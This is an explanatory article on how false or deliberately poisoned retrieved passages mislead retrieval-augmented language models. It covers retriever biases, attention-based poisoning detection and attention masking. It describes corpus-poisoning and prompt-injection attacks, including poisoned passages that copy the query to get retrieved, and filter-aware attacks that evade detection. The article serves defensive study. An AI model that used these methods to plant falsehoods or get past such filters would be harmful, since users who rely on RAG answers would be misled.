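# How False Retrieved Documents Mislead Retrieval-Augmented Language Models: Attention, Trust and Prompt Instructions

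## How a language model answers from retrieved documents, and how the documents can be false

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system answers a question by first fetching documents and then giving them to a language model along with the question. Web search assistants such as Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews work this way, as do many tools that answer from a company's own files. The documents can supply facts that are newer than the model's training data or missing from it, but they can also contain mistakes. When a document is on topic but false, a language model will often repeat the falsehood, sometimes on questions that it answers correctly without the document.

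Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) recorded one such case in *RAG-Stress* with a small open model, Llama-3-8B. Without a document, the model correctly answered a trivia question with Tomb Raider. The researchers then changed one assertion in a passage that supported this answer so that it supported a different title, Uncharted. Given the altered passage, the model answered Uncharted when the prompt made the documents the primary source of truth, but still answered Tomb Raider when the prompt told it to prefer its own knowledge where the documents contradicted well-known facts. The researchers picked this example after looking through the outputs, so it illustrates the effect but doesn't show how common it is.

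### From question to answer

The documents come from a corpus, such as an encyclopedia, a collection of news articles or an archive of office files. Before anyone asks a question, software splits the corpus into passages short enough to fit in a model's input. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They split a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each.

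A component called the retriever then scores the passages against the question. It usually converts the question into a vector (a list of numbers), compares it with a vector computed earlier for each passage, and ranks the passages by similarity. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) writes the score of passage T for question Q as Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(T)), where f_Q and f_T are the programs that produce the question and passage vectors, and Sim is a measure of similarity such as the dot product. The system keeps the k passages with the highest scores, where k is often five or ten.

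Last, the system joins these passages to an instruction and the question, and the model writes the answer:

answer = LLM(instruction + passages + question)

The plus signs mean that the pieces of text are joined end to end, in an order that varies between systems. The instruction sets the form of the answer. It may also contain a source-priority instruction, a line that specifies whether the model should follow the passage or its own knowledge when they disagree. The two prompts in the Tomb Raider case differed only in that line.

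No step in this chain checks whether a passage is true. The retriever scores each passage by its similarity to the question, so a passage that names Uncharted where the original named Tomb Raider scores about as high as the original. In the 2020 design, the model processed each passage separately and the retriever's scores weighted the results, so a low-scoring passage counted for less. The common layout today puts all k passages in one block of text without their scores.

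### Tokens and attention

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, the design behind most current language models. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each input token into a vector, passes the vectors through a stack of layers, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The system picks one, appends it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Because each new token becomes part of the input for the next, an answer that has started on a false name will usually finish it.

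Attention is the step that moves information between positions in the text. At every position the layer computes a query vector q, a key vector k and a value vector v. To find how much position i draws on position j, it takes the dot product of query i and key j, divides by the square root of the vectors' length d, and turns the results into weights with a function called softmax:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

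The sum runs over every token that position i can attend to, which in a model that generates text means the token itself and all the tokens before it. The layer then multiplies each value vector by its attention weight, adds up the results, and passes on the total.

The attention weights from one position always add up to 1, so one token can gain weight only if others lose it. Suppose three tokens have scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0. Softmax gives them weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the first score rises to 3, the weights become 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, although the other two scores stay the same. A passage whose tokens match the query well can therefore reduce the weight on the question or on another passage. A token with a large weight may still have little effect on the answer, because its value vector determines what it contributes.

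Each layer runs several of these computations, called attention heads, in parallel. Each head learns its own way of producing queries, keys and values. The original transformer had eight heads per layer. When Vaswani and colleagues inspected the weights, they found that individual heads had learned different tasks, so it makes sense to search a model for the heads that copy from a passage.

The formula has no term for a token's source. The instruction, passages and question form one sequence, and the model can tell them apart only by what it learned in training about wording, position and layout.

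### Stored knowledge and knowledge conflicts

The passages compete with the model's parametric knowledge, which is what it can state from its trained weights (its parameters) alone. Lewis and colleagues tested their retrieval system on Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions. When no retrieved passage contained the right answer, the system still gave it 11.8% of the time. They also gave the language model, without any documents, the words "The Sun" as the beginning of a text about Hemingway, and it completed the title *The Sun Also Rises*.

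Researchers find out what a model knows by asking it the question without a passage. The reply is its closed-book answer. *FutureBench* (2026), a test of questions about dated news events, instructs the model to abstain if it cannot answer, and sorts the questions into known and unknown separately for each model. Zhou and colleagues ask for a short phrase and offer no way to abstain, so some of their correct closed-book answers are presumably guesses. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a blind guess is right a quarter of the time. Zhou and colleagues describe what they measure as a change in behaviour, and do not claim that the model held stable knowledge beforehand.

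A knowledge conflict is a disagreement between or within these sources. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs*, surveyed the research and sorted conflicts into three kinds, which papers from 2026 still use. In a context-memory conflict, a retrieved passage contradicts the model's memory, as in the Tomb Raider case. In an inter-context conflict, passages contradict each other, as when one article names a former minister and another the present one. In an intra-memory conflict, the model's memory is inconsistent, so the model answers the same question differently when the wording changes, often because the training data contained both answers.

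*Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) attributes conflicts between passages to noise, outdated documents and crafted misinformation. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) divides these conflicts into six types, including differences of perspective and ambiguity, where neither passage has to be false. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) points out that conflicts within a model's memory have been studied much less. They are also harder to control in an experiment, because changing what a model's weights hold from training is harder than rewriting a passage.

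When a retrieved passage conflicts with the model's memory, often the passage is right and the memory is out of date. Retrieval is used in large part to correct such outdated memory. Whether the passage is true or false, the model has text that supports one answer and weights that favour another. Some false passages cause no conflict, because the model learned no competing answer in training.

Laboratory tests deliberately create conflicts between a passage and what the model learned in training, and real retrieval seems to produce them less often. Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, compared synthetic test sets with DRUID, a set of real-world evidence for checking claims. Conflicts were rare in the real material, and the synthetic sets overstated their impact. A failure rate measured on edited passages therefore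 measures how often a model fails when given a false passage, but not how often users' models are given one.

### How a document comes to be false

A contaminated document is any retrievable document with false content. Some of these falsehoods are honest mistakes. Lewis and colleagues conceded that Wikipedia would probably never be entirely factual.

Other documents were true when written but have gone out of date. Lewis and colleagues built one index from Wikipedia as of December 2016 and another from December 2018, then asked questions of the form "Who is the President of Peru?" about 82 world leaders who had changed in between. With the 2016 index, the system named the 2016 leader 70% of the time and the 2018 leader 4% of the time. With the 2018 index, it named the 2018 leader 68% of the time and the 2016 leader 12%. They ran the test to show that an operator can update the system's answers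 by swapping the index, without retraining. The same figures imply that a system still using the 2016 index in December 2018 would have answered most of these questions with the name of a former leader.

Circulating misinformation is false text that people wrote to influence other people, and it enters the corpus with other text from the web. A poisoned document is written to change a system's answer instead. In Zou and colleagues' running example, an attacker targets the question of who runs OpenAI with a short passage reporting that Tim Cook has joined the company as chief executive. Attackers could get such text into a corpus by editing Wikipedia or setting up a website, and an insider could add it to a company database. Zou and colleagues cite an earlier, conservative estimate that attackers could edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents.

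A passage in the prompt mostly does not show how an error got into it. A mistyped date and a deliberately planted one can be exactly the same tokens. The source of the error makes more difference to the surrounding text, because poisoned text is written so that the retriever will find it and may come in several versions that agree with one another. Zou and colleagues' standard attack uses five for each question.

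Some hostile documents make no false claim about the subject and instead contain a hidden command, such as one to output a certain answer whenever a certain question comes up. This is called prompt injection, and it works when the model mistakes part of a document for an instruction. It needs a different defence from false passages, which mislead the model even when it answers from the documents as its operator intended. In their full prompt, Zhou and colleagues tell the model to treat passage text as evidence and not as instructions. This may help against injected commands, but it does not protect against a passage that gives the wrong city.

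The concern here is false content. The literature sometimes mixes it with prompt injection because the same score can measure both. Zou and colleagues tested a prompt-injection attack alongside their false passages and measured both by attack success rate, but listed the results separately. When a study pools the two, it is hard to tell from the combined figure how models handle false evidence.

### Four measures

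To count how often a false passage misleads a model, an experimenter has to decide beforehand which wrong answer to look for. Zhou and colleagues explain this with an invented institute. In the clean passage, the institute was founded in Northbridge in 1984. The edited passage changes Northbridge to Southbridge, which is the planted answer, also called the foil or target answer in other papers. If a model answered "Westbridge", it would be wrong, but the experimenter could not attribute the error to the edited passage.

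False-answer adoption is the share of responses that give the planted answer when the model sees a false passage. The misleading rate counts the same thing only over questions that the model answered correctly closed-book:

$$\text{misleading rate} = \frac{\text{planted answers on questions correct closed-book}}{\text{all questions correct closed-book}}$$

Attack success rate measures the whole system. It is the share of target questions for which the system gives the planted answer after someone adds poisoned documents to the corpus, whether or not the retriever found those documents. Clean accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly from unaltered passages. It is used to check that the model can use a passage at all, and is separate from closed-book accuracy.

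The following counts are made up. They describe one model and 100 questions.

| Closed-book answer | Questions | Correct with true passage | Planted answer with false passage | Poisoned document retrieved | Planted answer from whole system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60 | 57 | 18 | 50 | 15 |
| Wrong or missing | 40 | 28 | 32 | 30 | 24 |
| All | 100 | 85 | 50 | 80 | 39 |

False-answer adoption is 50 out of 100, or 50%. The misleading rate is 18 out of 60, or 30%, because it counts only the questions that the model initially answered correctly. Attack success rate is 39%. The retriever missed the poisoned document on 20 questions, and the table assumes that the model never gave the planted answer on those questions. Clean accuracy is 85%, and subtracting any of the other figures from it has no clear meaning.

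A high attack success rate can thus include many questions that the system would have got wrong without the attack. In Zou and colleagues' experiment on Natural Questions, the system answered 70% of the target questions correctly before any attack, so there was no correct answer to overturn on the other 30%.

Measured attack success rates also depend on the scoring rule. Zou and colleagues count a success whenever the planted answer appears anywhere in the response. If the planted answer were Tim Cook, a reply explaining that Sam Altman, not Tim Cook, runs OpenAI would count as a success for the attacker. The success rates under this rule were never more than eight percentage points from those based on their own reading of the responses. Zhou and colleagues exclude any response that contains both the correct and the planted answer. When people checked 150 responses that this stricter rule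 had marked as planted answers, they agreed on 143.

The misleading rate also has a weakness for comparing models. A weaker model might answer only 30 of the 100 questions correctly closed-book but otherwise react to false passages at the same rates as the model in the table. Its misleading rate would still be 30%, but its false-answer adoption would rise from 50% to 65%. Models also differ in which questions they can answer. In Zhou and colleagues' study, Mistral-7B correctly answered 541 of 1,000 English medical exam questions closed-book, the fewest of any model, and GPT-5.6 answered the most, 912. The misleading rates of these two models are therefore measured on substantially different sets of questions.

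## Why false documents are retrieved

A false passage can mislead the model only if the retriever ranks it among the top k. Most current retrievers are dense retrievers, which use a neural network called an embedding model to turn the query and each passage into vectors. *MIRAGE* (2026), a system for protecting long answers from misinformation, uses a typical dense retriever that ranks passages by the dot product of the query and passage vectors. Papers often call this score cosine similarity because the dot product equals the cosine of the angle between the two vectors when every vector has length 1.

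The network learns from examples which texts should count as similar. Developers show it a question with a passage that answers it and adjust the weights to move the two vectors closer together. They also move the question's vector away from those of unrelated passages. *Fact or Facsimile?* (Wu, Zeng and Ding, 2025) credits this contrastive training with the retriever's ability to find a relevant passage that uses different words from the question. But the training doesn't contrast true passages with false copies of them, so it does little to move their vectors apart.

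An invented example shows what can happen. The question is "When did the Marrow Point lighthouse open?" The true passage reads "Keepers first lit the lamp on the headland in 1871." The false one reads "When did the Marrow Point lighthouse open? The Marrow Point lighthouse opened in 1894." Suppose that each vector has three numbers, the first for the lighthouse's name, the second for openings and dates, and the third for keepers and lamps. (Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and few of them have such a neat meaning.)

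| Text | Vector | Dot product with the question |
|---|---|---|
| Question | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | |
| False passage | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.48 + 0.48 + 0 = 0.96 |
| True passage | (0.48, 0.36, 0.8) | 0.384 + 0.216 + 0 = 0.60 |

The false passage ranks first by a wide margin. Changing 1894 to 1871 would make it true but would barely change its vector, because both years are dates in the same sentence, so its score would stay near 0.96.

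*Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) tested retrieval on groups of four nearly identical statements that gave different values for quantities such as the concentration at which a cancer drug takes effect. The average cosine similarity within a group was 0.977, and the retriever ranked the right statement first only 20% of the time, slightly below the 25% expected from picking one of the four at random.

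BM25, the standard keyword search method, scores a passage by how often it contains the question's words, with rare words counting for more. *Evaluating Factual Density in Multi-Source RAG* (2026) notes that neither BM25 nor cosine similarity is designed to measure factual quality. Some systems add a separate score for the source. *MIRAGE* gives claims from Wikipedia a trust weight of 0.90 and claims from forums 0.20, as a minor term in a later step. These weights measure the source's reputation, so a false claim added to a Wikipedia article would also get 0.90.

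### What retrievers retain of the facts

Many dense retrievers are built from language models, which have stored knowledge, so their scores could still partly reflect whether a text is true. Wu and colleagues tested this on nine retrievers and three rerankers (models that re-score a retriever's shortlist). Each test item had an opening text and four continuations, one true and three with a small factual error. The original language models chose the continuation they found most probable and were typically right 60 to 70% of the time. The retrievers chose by cosine similarity and were mostly right 25 to 35% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

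Wu and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 reword the true continuations to share as little wording as possible with the opening. The retriever they tested still chose correctly on only about 30% of the items it had previously got right, so most of its correct choices had depended on wording. The comparison puts retrievers at a slight disadvantage, since language models are trained to continue text and retrievers aren't. Still, a retriever would have to make the same kind of choice, between a true sentence and a slightly altered one, to keep out an edited passage.

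Retrievers do keep some of the knowledge stored in their underlying models, but it gives little protection against false documents. Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026), in *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, gave eight retrievers pairs of short sentences. For a question about the citizenship of Mukul Roy, one sentence named India and the other Bulgaria. In 62.5 to 94.6% of pairs, the retrievers preferred the sentence with the answer their underlying model already favoured. Avigad and colleagues had selected questions on which the model favoured the standard answer, so these rates don't apply to questions in general. The selection may also explain why the retrievers did so much better here than in Wu and colleagues' test.

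This preference could lower the ranking of a false passage whose planted answer is unlikely. However, the preference is for the familiar name, whatever the sentence containing it claims. In a second set of pairs, the familiar name appeared in a sentence on the wrong subject, such as "Mukul Roy died in India", while the other sentence stated the Bulgarian citizenship. Depending on the retriever, the sentence on the wrong subject ranked higher 36.6 to 65.0% of the time. Avigad and colleagues also point out that the bias can favour stale answers when facts change. For example, a retriever built on a model that learned a former president's name may favour the outdated page.

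### Short, early and literal matches

In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) inspected 60 retrieval failures, then separately tested each bias they suspected as a cause. They used Wikipedia articles in which annotators had marked facts and the sentences supporting them, so they could move or remove the answer sentence while controlling the rest of the text. For each bias, they built 250 pairs of documents, both containing the right answer, and compared the two documents' retrieval scores for the same question.

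| Bias | Document that retrievers preferred | Document it was compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Brevity | The answer sentence alone | The answer sentence followed by other sentences from the article |
| Position | The answer sentence at the start | The same sentence at the end |
| Literal match | The same short name as in the question ("Seyhun") | A longer form of the name ("Houshang Seyhoun") |
| Repetition | The answer sentence and two more that mention the name | The answer sentence and two that don't |

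The brevity bias probably arises because the retriever compresses a whole document into one vector, where unrelated sentences dilute the answer. In *Masking or Mitigating?*, Goyal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) repeated the tests with six retrievers and found a significant effect in 21 of 24 retriever-bias pairs. The brevity bias was the strongest, with an average t-statistic of 15.57, compared with a little over 5 each for position and repetition. The t-statistic is the average difference in score divided by its standard error, so it measures how consistent a preference is, not how many places a passage gains in the ranking.

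Fayyaz and colleagues also tested the biases in combination. For a question about the publisher of the game Assassin's Creed Unity, one document repeated the game's name and mentioned its mixed reviews but did not name a publisher. The other named the publisher, Ubisoft, in the middle of eight unrelated sentences about a town in Nigeria. Six common retrievers ranked the document with the answer higher in only 0.4 to 2.4% of such pairs. Two models that need more computation, ColBERTv2 and ReasonIR-8B, did so in 7.6% and 8.0%. Few real documents surround their answer with so much unrelated text, so these figures describe an extreme case. On ordinary questions from Natural Questions, five of the six retrievers placed 68 to 75% of the relevant passages in their top ten results.

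Fayyaz and colleagues then poisoned the short document by adding a sentence with a planted answer, in this case Electronic Arts. All the retrievers ranked it above the true document every time. They also gave each kind of document directly to GPT-4o, a 2024 model. GPT-4o answered 93.6% of the questions correctly with the true document, 64.8% with no document, 62.8% with the short document that lacked an answer, and 30.8% with the poisoned one. The accuracy of the smaller GPT-4o-mini fell from 52.0% with no document to 32.0% with the poisoned one.

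A false document more than halved GPT-4o's accuracy compared with no document at all. The false text may not account for the entire drop, because the prompts also differed. The prompt with a document told the model to answer based on that document, while the prompt without one only asked for an answer. The scores count only correct answers, so we can't tell from them how many of the wrong answers were the planted one.

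Many systems have a language model rewrite the user's question before the search. In Goyal and colleagues' tests, rewriting cut the average t-statistic for these biases by 54%, but on the pairs that combined several biases, the three retrievers they report still chose the document with the answer at most 3.6% of the time. Their analysis suggests that rewriting mainly made the scores noisier, which lowers a t-statistic without removing the preference. Searching with a made-up answer document instead of the question raised the best retriever's rate to 20%. A variant reached 26%, but it required training the language model on the source article of each test pair, which would rarely be possible in practice.

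### Contamination aimed at particular questions

Pairwise tests don't show whether a contaminated document would reach the top ten in a corpus of thousands. Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, using 623 queries from two public collections, SciFact (scientific claims) and NFCorpus (nutrition and medicine). They added up to five documents per query, each containing the query either alone or followed by text from a prompt-injection benchmark or by harmless filler. These documents didn't argue for a false answer, and no language model answered from them, so the results concern retrieval only.

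With a hybrid retriever, which merges BM25 with an older vector method, a single added document reached the top ten for every SciFact query and for 88.9% of NFCorpus queries. Five added documents, 0.10% of the SciFact corpus, reduced the share of queries with any relevant document in the top ten from 66.3% to 54.7%. On NFCorpus, the share fell from 62.2% to 55.1%. In most cases, a model would therefore still receive genuine evidence alongside the added documents.

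The false documents were retrieved mainly because they contained a copy of the query. With BM25, the text after the query made almost no difference. With BGE-small, a pretrained dense retriever, documents containing only the query reached the top ten every time in both collections. On NFCorpus, adding the injection text lowered that rate slightly, to 98.8%, and displaced fewer relevant documents, which would fit a bias towards shorter documents.

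People who write false documents usually don't know a user's exact wording, so Sung and colleagues also tried documents with only two or four words from the query. On 162 long SciFact queries, two randomly chosen words covered about a fifth of the query's significant words, and the hybrid retriever still placed at least one of the five documents in the top ten 39.5% of the time. Four words covered about two fifths and raised this to 89.5%. The two-word rate was higher on NFCorpus, but most queries there have only one or two significant words, so two words are often the whole query. An honest but mistaken article on the right subject could easily share four words with a question, although the researchers did not test such articles.

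Contaminating the corpus for all queries at once caused documents aimed at one query to be retrieved for others too. On NFCorpus with the older vector method, 80.5% of queries retrieved a document aimed at them, while 96.6% retrieved at least one contaminated document.

One obvious defence is to reject passages that repeat too much of the query. Sung and colleagues' filter measured the share of the query's words that a passage contained, giving rare words more weight. Rejecting passages with a weighted share of 95% or more removed every document that contained the full query. The filter also made retrieval worse on the clean corpus, as measured by nDCG, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when relevant documents rank near the top. The score fell from 0.465 to 0.440 on SciFact and from 0.267 to 0.134 on NFCorpus.

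Documents with only four of the query's words were harder to remove. At the 95% threshold, they still reached the top ten for 78.0% of SciFact queries. A 40% threshold cut this to 5.3% but reduced nDCG on the clean corpus to 0.082, which left very little useful retrieval. Good answers also repeat words from the question, so a filter based on shared words removes them along with the contamination. Reranking the results for variety did not reduce exposure.

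### Language models as relevance judges

Some systems use a language model to rerank the shortlist. Such models process the question and passage together, so they are expected to detect when the two don't fit. Much of the evidence on this comes from a related task, in which models label passages for relevance so that researchers can evaluate search engines. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) notes that models in both roles are vulnerable to keyword stuffing, which means filling a text with likely search terms.

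Alaofi, Thomas and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*, tested nine models from 2023 and 2024. The best agreed with human assessors about as well as human assessors agree with one another, but many of their errors were on irrelevant passages that contained the query's words. To test whether the words themselves caused these errors, the researchers inserted the query at a random point in strings of random English words. With the simplest prompt, GPT-4 labelled about 26% of these nonsense passages "perfectly relevant", the top of a four-point scale. Two longer prompts reduced the error, and the newer GPT-4o was largely unaffected by the nonsense passages. Real but irrelevant passages with an inserted query misled the models more often, though GPT-4 usually gave these passages only the lowest positive label.

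*When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that four small open models also overestimated relevance. Asked for a yes-or-no judgement, the models called 19 to 45% of passages relevant when human assessors had not, and they were about as confident when wrong as when right. They also tended to rate summarised passages lower, whereas dense retrievers favour brevity. A language-model reranker might therefore correct the retriever's bias towards brevity but share its bias towards passages containing the query's words. Neither study included the largest current models, which may do better.

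Even a perfect judge of relevance might still accept a false passage. The top label on Alaofi and colleagues' scale is for a passage that is dedicated to the query and contains the exact answer. A passage that plainly states the wrong publisher appears to meet that description, unless the judge already knows the correct publisher.

The retriever selects passages that look relevant, so contaminated text can make up a much larger share of what the language model reads than of the corpus. In the SciFact test with five added documents per query, those documents made up a thousandth of the corpus but, on average, half of the hybrid retriever's top ten results. The usual prompt layout doesn't include any information about how rare they were in the corpus.

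## How attention concentrates on false passages

A false passage usually reaches the language model with several others, some true and some irrelevant. If one false passage in ten can change the answer, that passage presumably receives more than a tenth of the attention. Some researchers have measured whether it does, and others have run a stronger test by altering the attention and checking whether the answers change.

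### How a small difference in score grows

Softmax turns small differences between scores into large differences between weights. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, base an argument about misleading passages on this property. Dividing one token's weight by another's cancels the sum in the denominator and leaves

$$\frac{a_2}{a_1} = \exp(s_2 - s_1)$$

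where s₁ and s₂ are the two tokens' scaled scores. Suppose a token in a true passage scores 2 and a token in a false passage scores 3, perhaps because the false passage repeats the question's wording. Since e² is about 7.4 and e³ about 20.1, the token in the true passage gets 27% of the weight and the token in the false passage gets 73%. If the second token scored 4, it would get 88%.

A real model's prompt contains hundreds or thousands of tokens, so a small lead in score rarely produces a majority of the weight. If one token scores 3 and nine others score 2, the first gets 23% of the weight and the others get 8.5% each. A false passage may also have the highest scores in some attention heads but not in others. The language model computes these scores, not the retriever, so the passage that ranked first in the search may not receive the most attention.

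Mohsin and colleagues treat the model's answer as an average of the answers it would give from each passage alone, weighted by each passage's share of attention. Transformers do not compute such an average, and the survey doesn't test how good the approximation is. Mohsin and colleagues also conclude that attention "lacks an intrinsic mechanism to down-weight misinformation". The attention formula does lack one, but a model could still learn in training to give low scores to text that contradicts the other passages. Softmax can turn a small advantage into a large one, but this doesn't show that false passages have the advantage.

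### Measuring attention passage by passage

To detect and remove poisoned passages, *Through the Stealth Lens* (Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues, 2026) measured how much attention they receive. Its Normalized Passage Attention Score (NPAS) is one passage's share of the attention from the answer to all the passages.

To compute it, they first average the attention weights over all the model's layers and heads. This gives one number A[i, j] for each answer token i and input token j. For each passage z, they then take the α tokens that receive the most attention and add up their weights over all l tokens of the answer:

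$$\text{Score}(z) = \sum_{i=1}^{l} \; \sum_{j \in \text{Top}_\alpha(z)} A[i,j]$$

Finally, they divide by the total for all k passages and express the result as a percentage:

$$\text{NPAS}(z_t) = 100 \times \frac{\text{Score}(z_t)}{\text{Score}(z_1) + \dots + \text{Score}(z_k)}$$

The limit α keeps a long passage from scoring high merely because it has more tokens. The researchers tried limits of 5 and 10 tokens, and no limit.

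In one example, the question was how many of the six planned central towers of Barcelona's Sagrada Família were complete. The correct answer was 5, but Llama 2 gave the planted answer, 3. Tokens such as "3", "of" and "6" in the poisoned passage received more attention than many of the true passages did in total.

The researchers detect this kind of concentration by its variance. If the model drew equally on ten passages, each would score 10%. Suppose instead that one passage scores 37% and the other nine score 7% each. The mean is still 10, and the variance is the average squared distance from the mean:

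$$\frac{(37-10)^2 + 9 \times (7-10)^2}{10} = \frac{729 + 81}{10} = 81$$

This variance is well above the researchers' threshold of 26.2, which is the mean variance across many clean sets of passages plus one standard deviation. If the other nine passages get equal attention, a single passage pushes the variance over the threshold when it gets a little over 25% of the total attention.

When the variance is above a set threshold, the researchers' filter removes the highest-scoring passage and recomputes the scores for the rest. It repeats this until the variance falls below the threshold or it has removed as many passages as the operator allows. In the main tests, the limit was one passage.

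### What the filter detected

Choudhary and colleagues tested five models on 100 questions from each dataset. Each prompt contained ten passages, mostly from Google Search, and one of them was poisoned. They couldn't read GPT-4o's attention weights, so they used Mistral-7B's instead. The table gives attack success rates on RealtimeQA, a dataset of news questions, for the version of the filter with no token limit.

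| Model | Injected instruction, no filter | Injected instruction, filter | False passage, no filter | False passage, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 88.2% | 5.0% | 17.2% | 6.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 26.6% | 2.4% | 23.4% | 8.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.0% | 2.8% | 29.4% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (7B version) | 49.6% | 10.3% | 17.0% | 8.6% |
| GPT-4o | 33.4% | 7.0% | 26.6% | 9.2% |

The highest figure, 88.2%, comes from an injected instruction that told the model what to answer. The false passages, which Choudhary and colleagues took from Zou and colleagues' attack, were much less effective against the same model. Across all five models and three sets of questions, they succeeded 5.2 to 30.0% of the time without the filter, with an average of 17.6%. The filter reduced the average to 6.5%. False content from a method called CorruptRAG was more effective, succeeding 63.4% of the time against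 Llama 2 on RealtimeQA without the filter and 38.8% with it.

The other passages in the prompt seem to strongly affect how often false passages succeed. On Natural Questions, Zou and colleagues' false passages succeeded against Mistral-7B, Llama 2 and GPT-4o 5.2 to 9.2% of the time when the other passages came from Google, and 34.6 to 50.4% of the time when they came from Wikipedia. Google's results may have agreed on the correct answer more often than the Wikipedia passages did.

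The filter also removes useful passages. It removed at least one passage in 9 to 36% of clean sets, depending on the model and dataset, and lowered accuracy without an attack by an average of 4 to 6 percentage points. On Natural Questions with Google results, the false passages rarely misled Llama 2 even without the filter, and adding it lowered accuracy under attack from 56.8% to 51.8%. Attackers who know about the filter can write text that draws less conspicuous attention, and such attacks succeeded up to 35% of the time.

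In a separate test, the researchers compared two sets of passages for the same question, one clean and one with a poisoned passage, and guessed that the set with the higher variance in attention was the poisoned one. They were right 78% of the time on average, compared with 50% by chance. Because they counted only successful attacks, the result shows that attention is usually more concentrated when a poisoned passage has determined the answer, but not how often poisoned passages attract attention in general.

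The average also combines injected instructions with false passages. The false passages were about twice as long as the true ones, partly because each contained its text twice. Their detection rate, averaged over four models and three datasets, was 67% when the score counted only the top five tokens and 82% with no limit. For the injected instructions, which were about as long as the true passages or shorter, removing the limit lowered the average from 86% to 81%. So part of the signal from the false passages probably comes from their length.

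### Whether attention explains the answer

Researchers disagree about how far attention weights explain what a model writes. One reason to use them is that attention is the only step in a transformer that moves information between positions, so a passage that received no attention in any layer could not affect the answer. Recording the weights also takes little extra compute, because the model calculates them anyway.

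The main objection is that a large attention weight doesn't guarantee a large effect. The value vector may contribute little, or later layers may cancel its contribution. The layers also mix information between tokens, so a vector at one passage's position may already contain information from another passage. NPAS averages over all heads, so it counts heads that barely affect the answer as much as heads that largely determine it.

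*A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) provides some evidence for this objection. It compares several estimates of how much each input position influences the output with directly measured influence, in 30 combinations of model and dataset. One estimate multiplies the attention weights across layers. Another also accounts for residual connections, which carry each token's vector past the attention step and add it to the result. Including these connections, in proportions adapted to each layer, reduced the average error by about 85%, so attention weights alone gave a rather poor estimate of each position's influence.

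Choudhary and colleagues use attention as a proxy that works in practice, and they state explicitly that they do not claim it measures a passage's causal influence. Two features of their measure make a causal reading particularly doubtful.

The NPAS score depends on the answer because it adds up attention from the answer's own tokens. Once a model has begun to write a false name, it will draw on the passage that contains the rest of the name. This later attention helps complete the false answer but did not lead the model to choose that answer.

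A poisoned passage is also typically the only one in the set that supports its answer, while several clean passages support the correct one, so attention to the correct answer can spread over them. A lone true passage among nine that lack the answer could therefore produce the same high variance as a lone false one, and Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge that their filter may remove such a passage. The score seems to detect that an answer rests on a single source, whether or not that source is false.

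### Blocking attention between passages

Dekel, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2026), in *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention*, altered the model's attention instead of only measuring it. In a standard model, tokens in one retrieved passage can attend to earlier passages, so their vectors can contain information from those passages. Dekel and colleagues suspected that this is partly how false passages mislead the model.

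One method blocks attention between passages with a mask, a table that specifies which tokens may attend to which. For example, a token in the third passage can attend to the instruction and to earlier tokens in the third passage, but not to the first or second passage. The question and the answer come after the passages and can still attend to all of them. The mask applies in every layer and head and does not require retraining.

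The researchers tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 1,000 questions from each of three datasets. GPT-4o wrote the planted answers and the false passages. In the main tests, the researchers put one false passage directly into the retrieved set, so every prompt contained one. The table shows attack success rates for two sizes of Llama with five passages and the dense retriever E5.

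| Dataset | Llama 8B, standard | Llama 8B, masked | Llama 70B, standard | Llama 70B, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 41% | 17% | 39% | 18% |
| TriviaQA | 47% | 20% | 42% | 23% |
| HotpotQA | 68% | 41% | 59% | 40% |

Accuracy rose by less than attack success fell. For the 8B model on Natural Questions, the planted answer became 24 points less common, but the correct answer became only 4 points more common, an increase that was not statistically significant. Many answers changed from the planted one to another wrong answer. The mask also helped less against several false passages. When two of the five passages were false, it reduced attack success on Natural Questions from 52% to 39%.

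These results show that the pattern of attention affects how often a model adopts a false answer. They don't show that false passages corrupt the true ones. In the main tests the false passage came last, just before the question, so the model's representations of the true passages could not contain information from it even without the mask, and something else must explain the drop. With standard attention, the representation of the last passage can contain information from all the others, which may make its content easier for the model to use. The researchers did not test this.

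A further test on Natural Questions varied the false passage's position. The mask reduced the attack success rate against Llama 8B from 42% to 28% when the false passage came first, where it could affect all the others, and from 45% to 27% when it came last. The similar reductions suggest that corruption of the true passages is not the main cause. The main results give 41% and 17% for what appears to be the same setup as the test with the false passage last, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

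Dekel and colleagues looked for corruption more directly in the model's hidden states, the vectors it computes for each token at each layer. They kept the false passage in the prompt and computed these vectors for the true passages with and without the mask. They then hid every passage except one true one, gave the model the stored vectors for that passage, and measured the probability it assigned to the first token of the correct answer. This probability averaged 4.9% with vectors from standard attention and 6.0% with vectors from masked attention.

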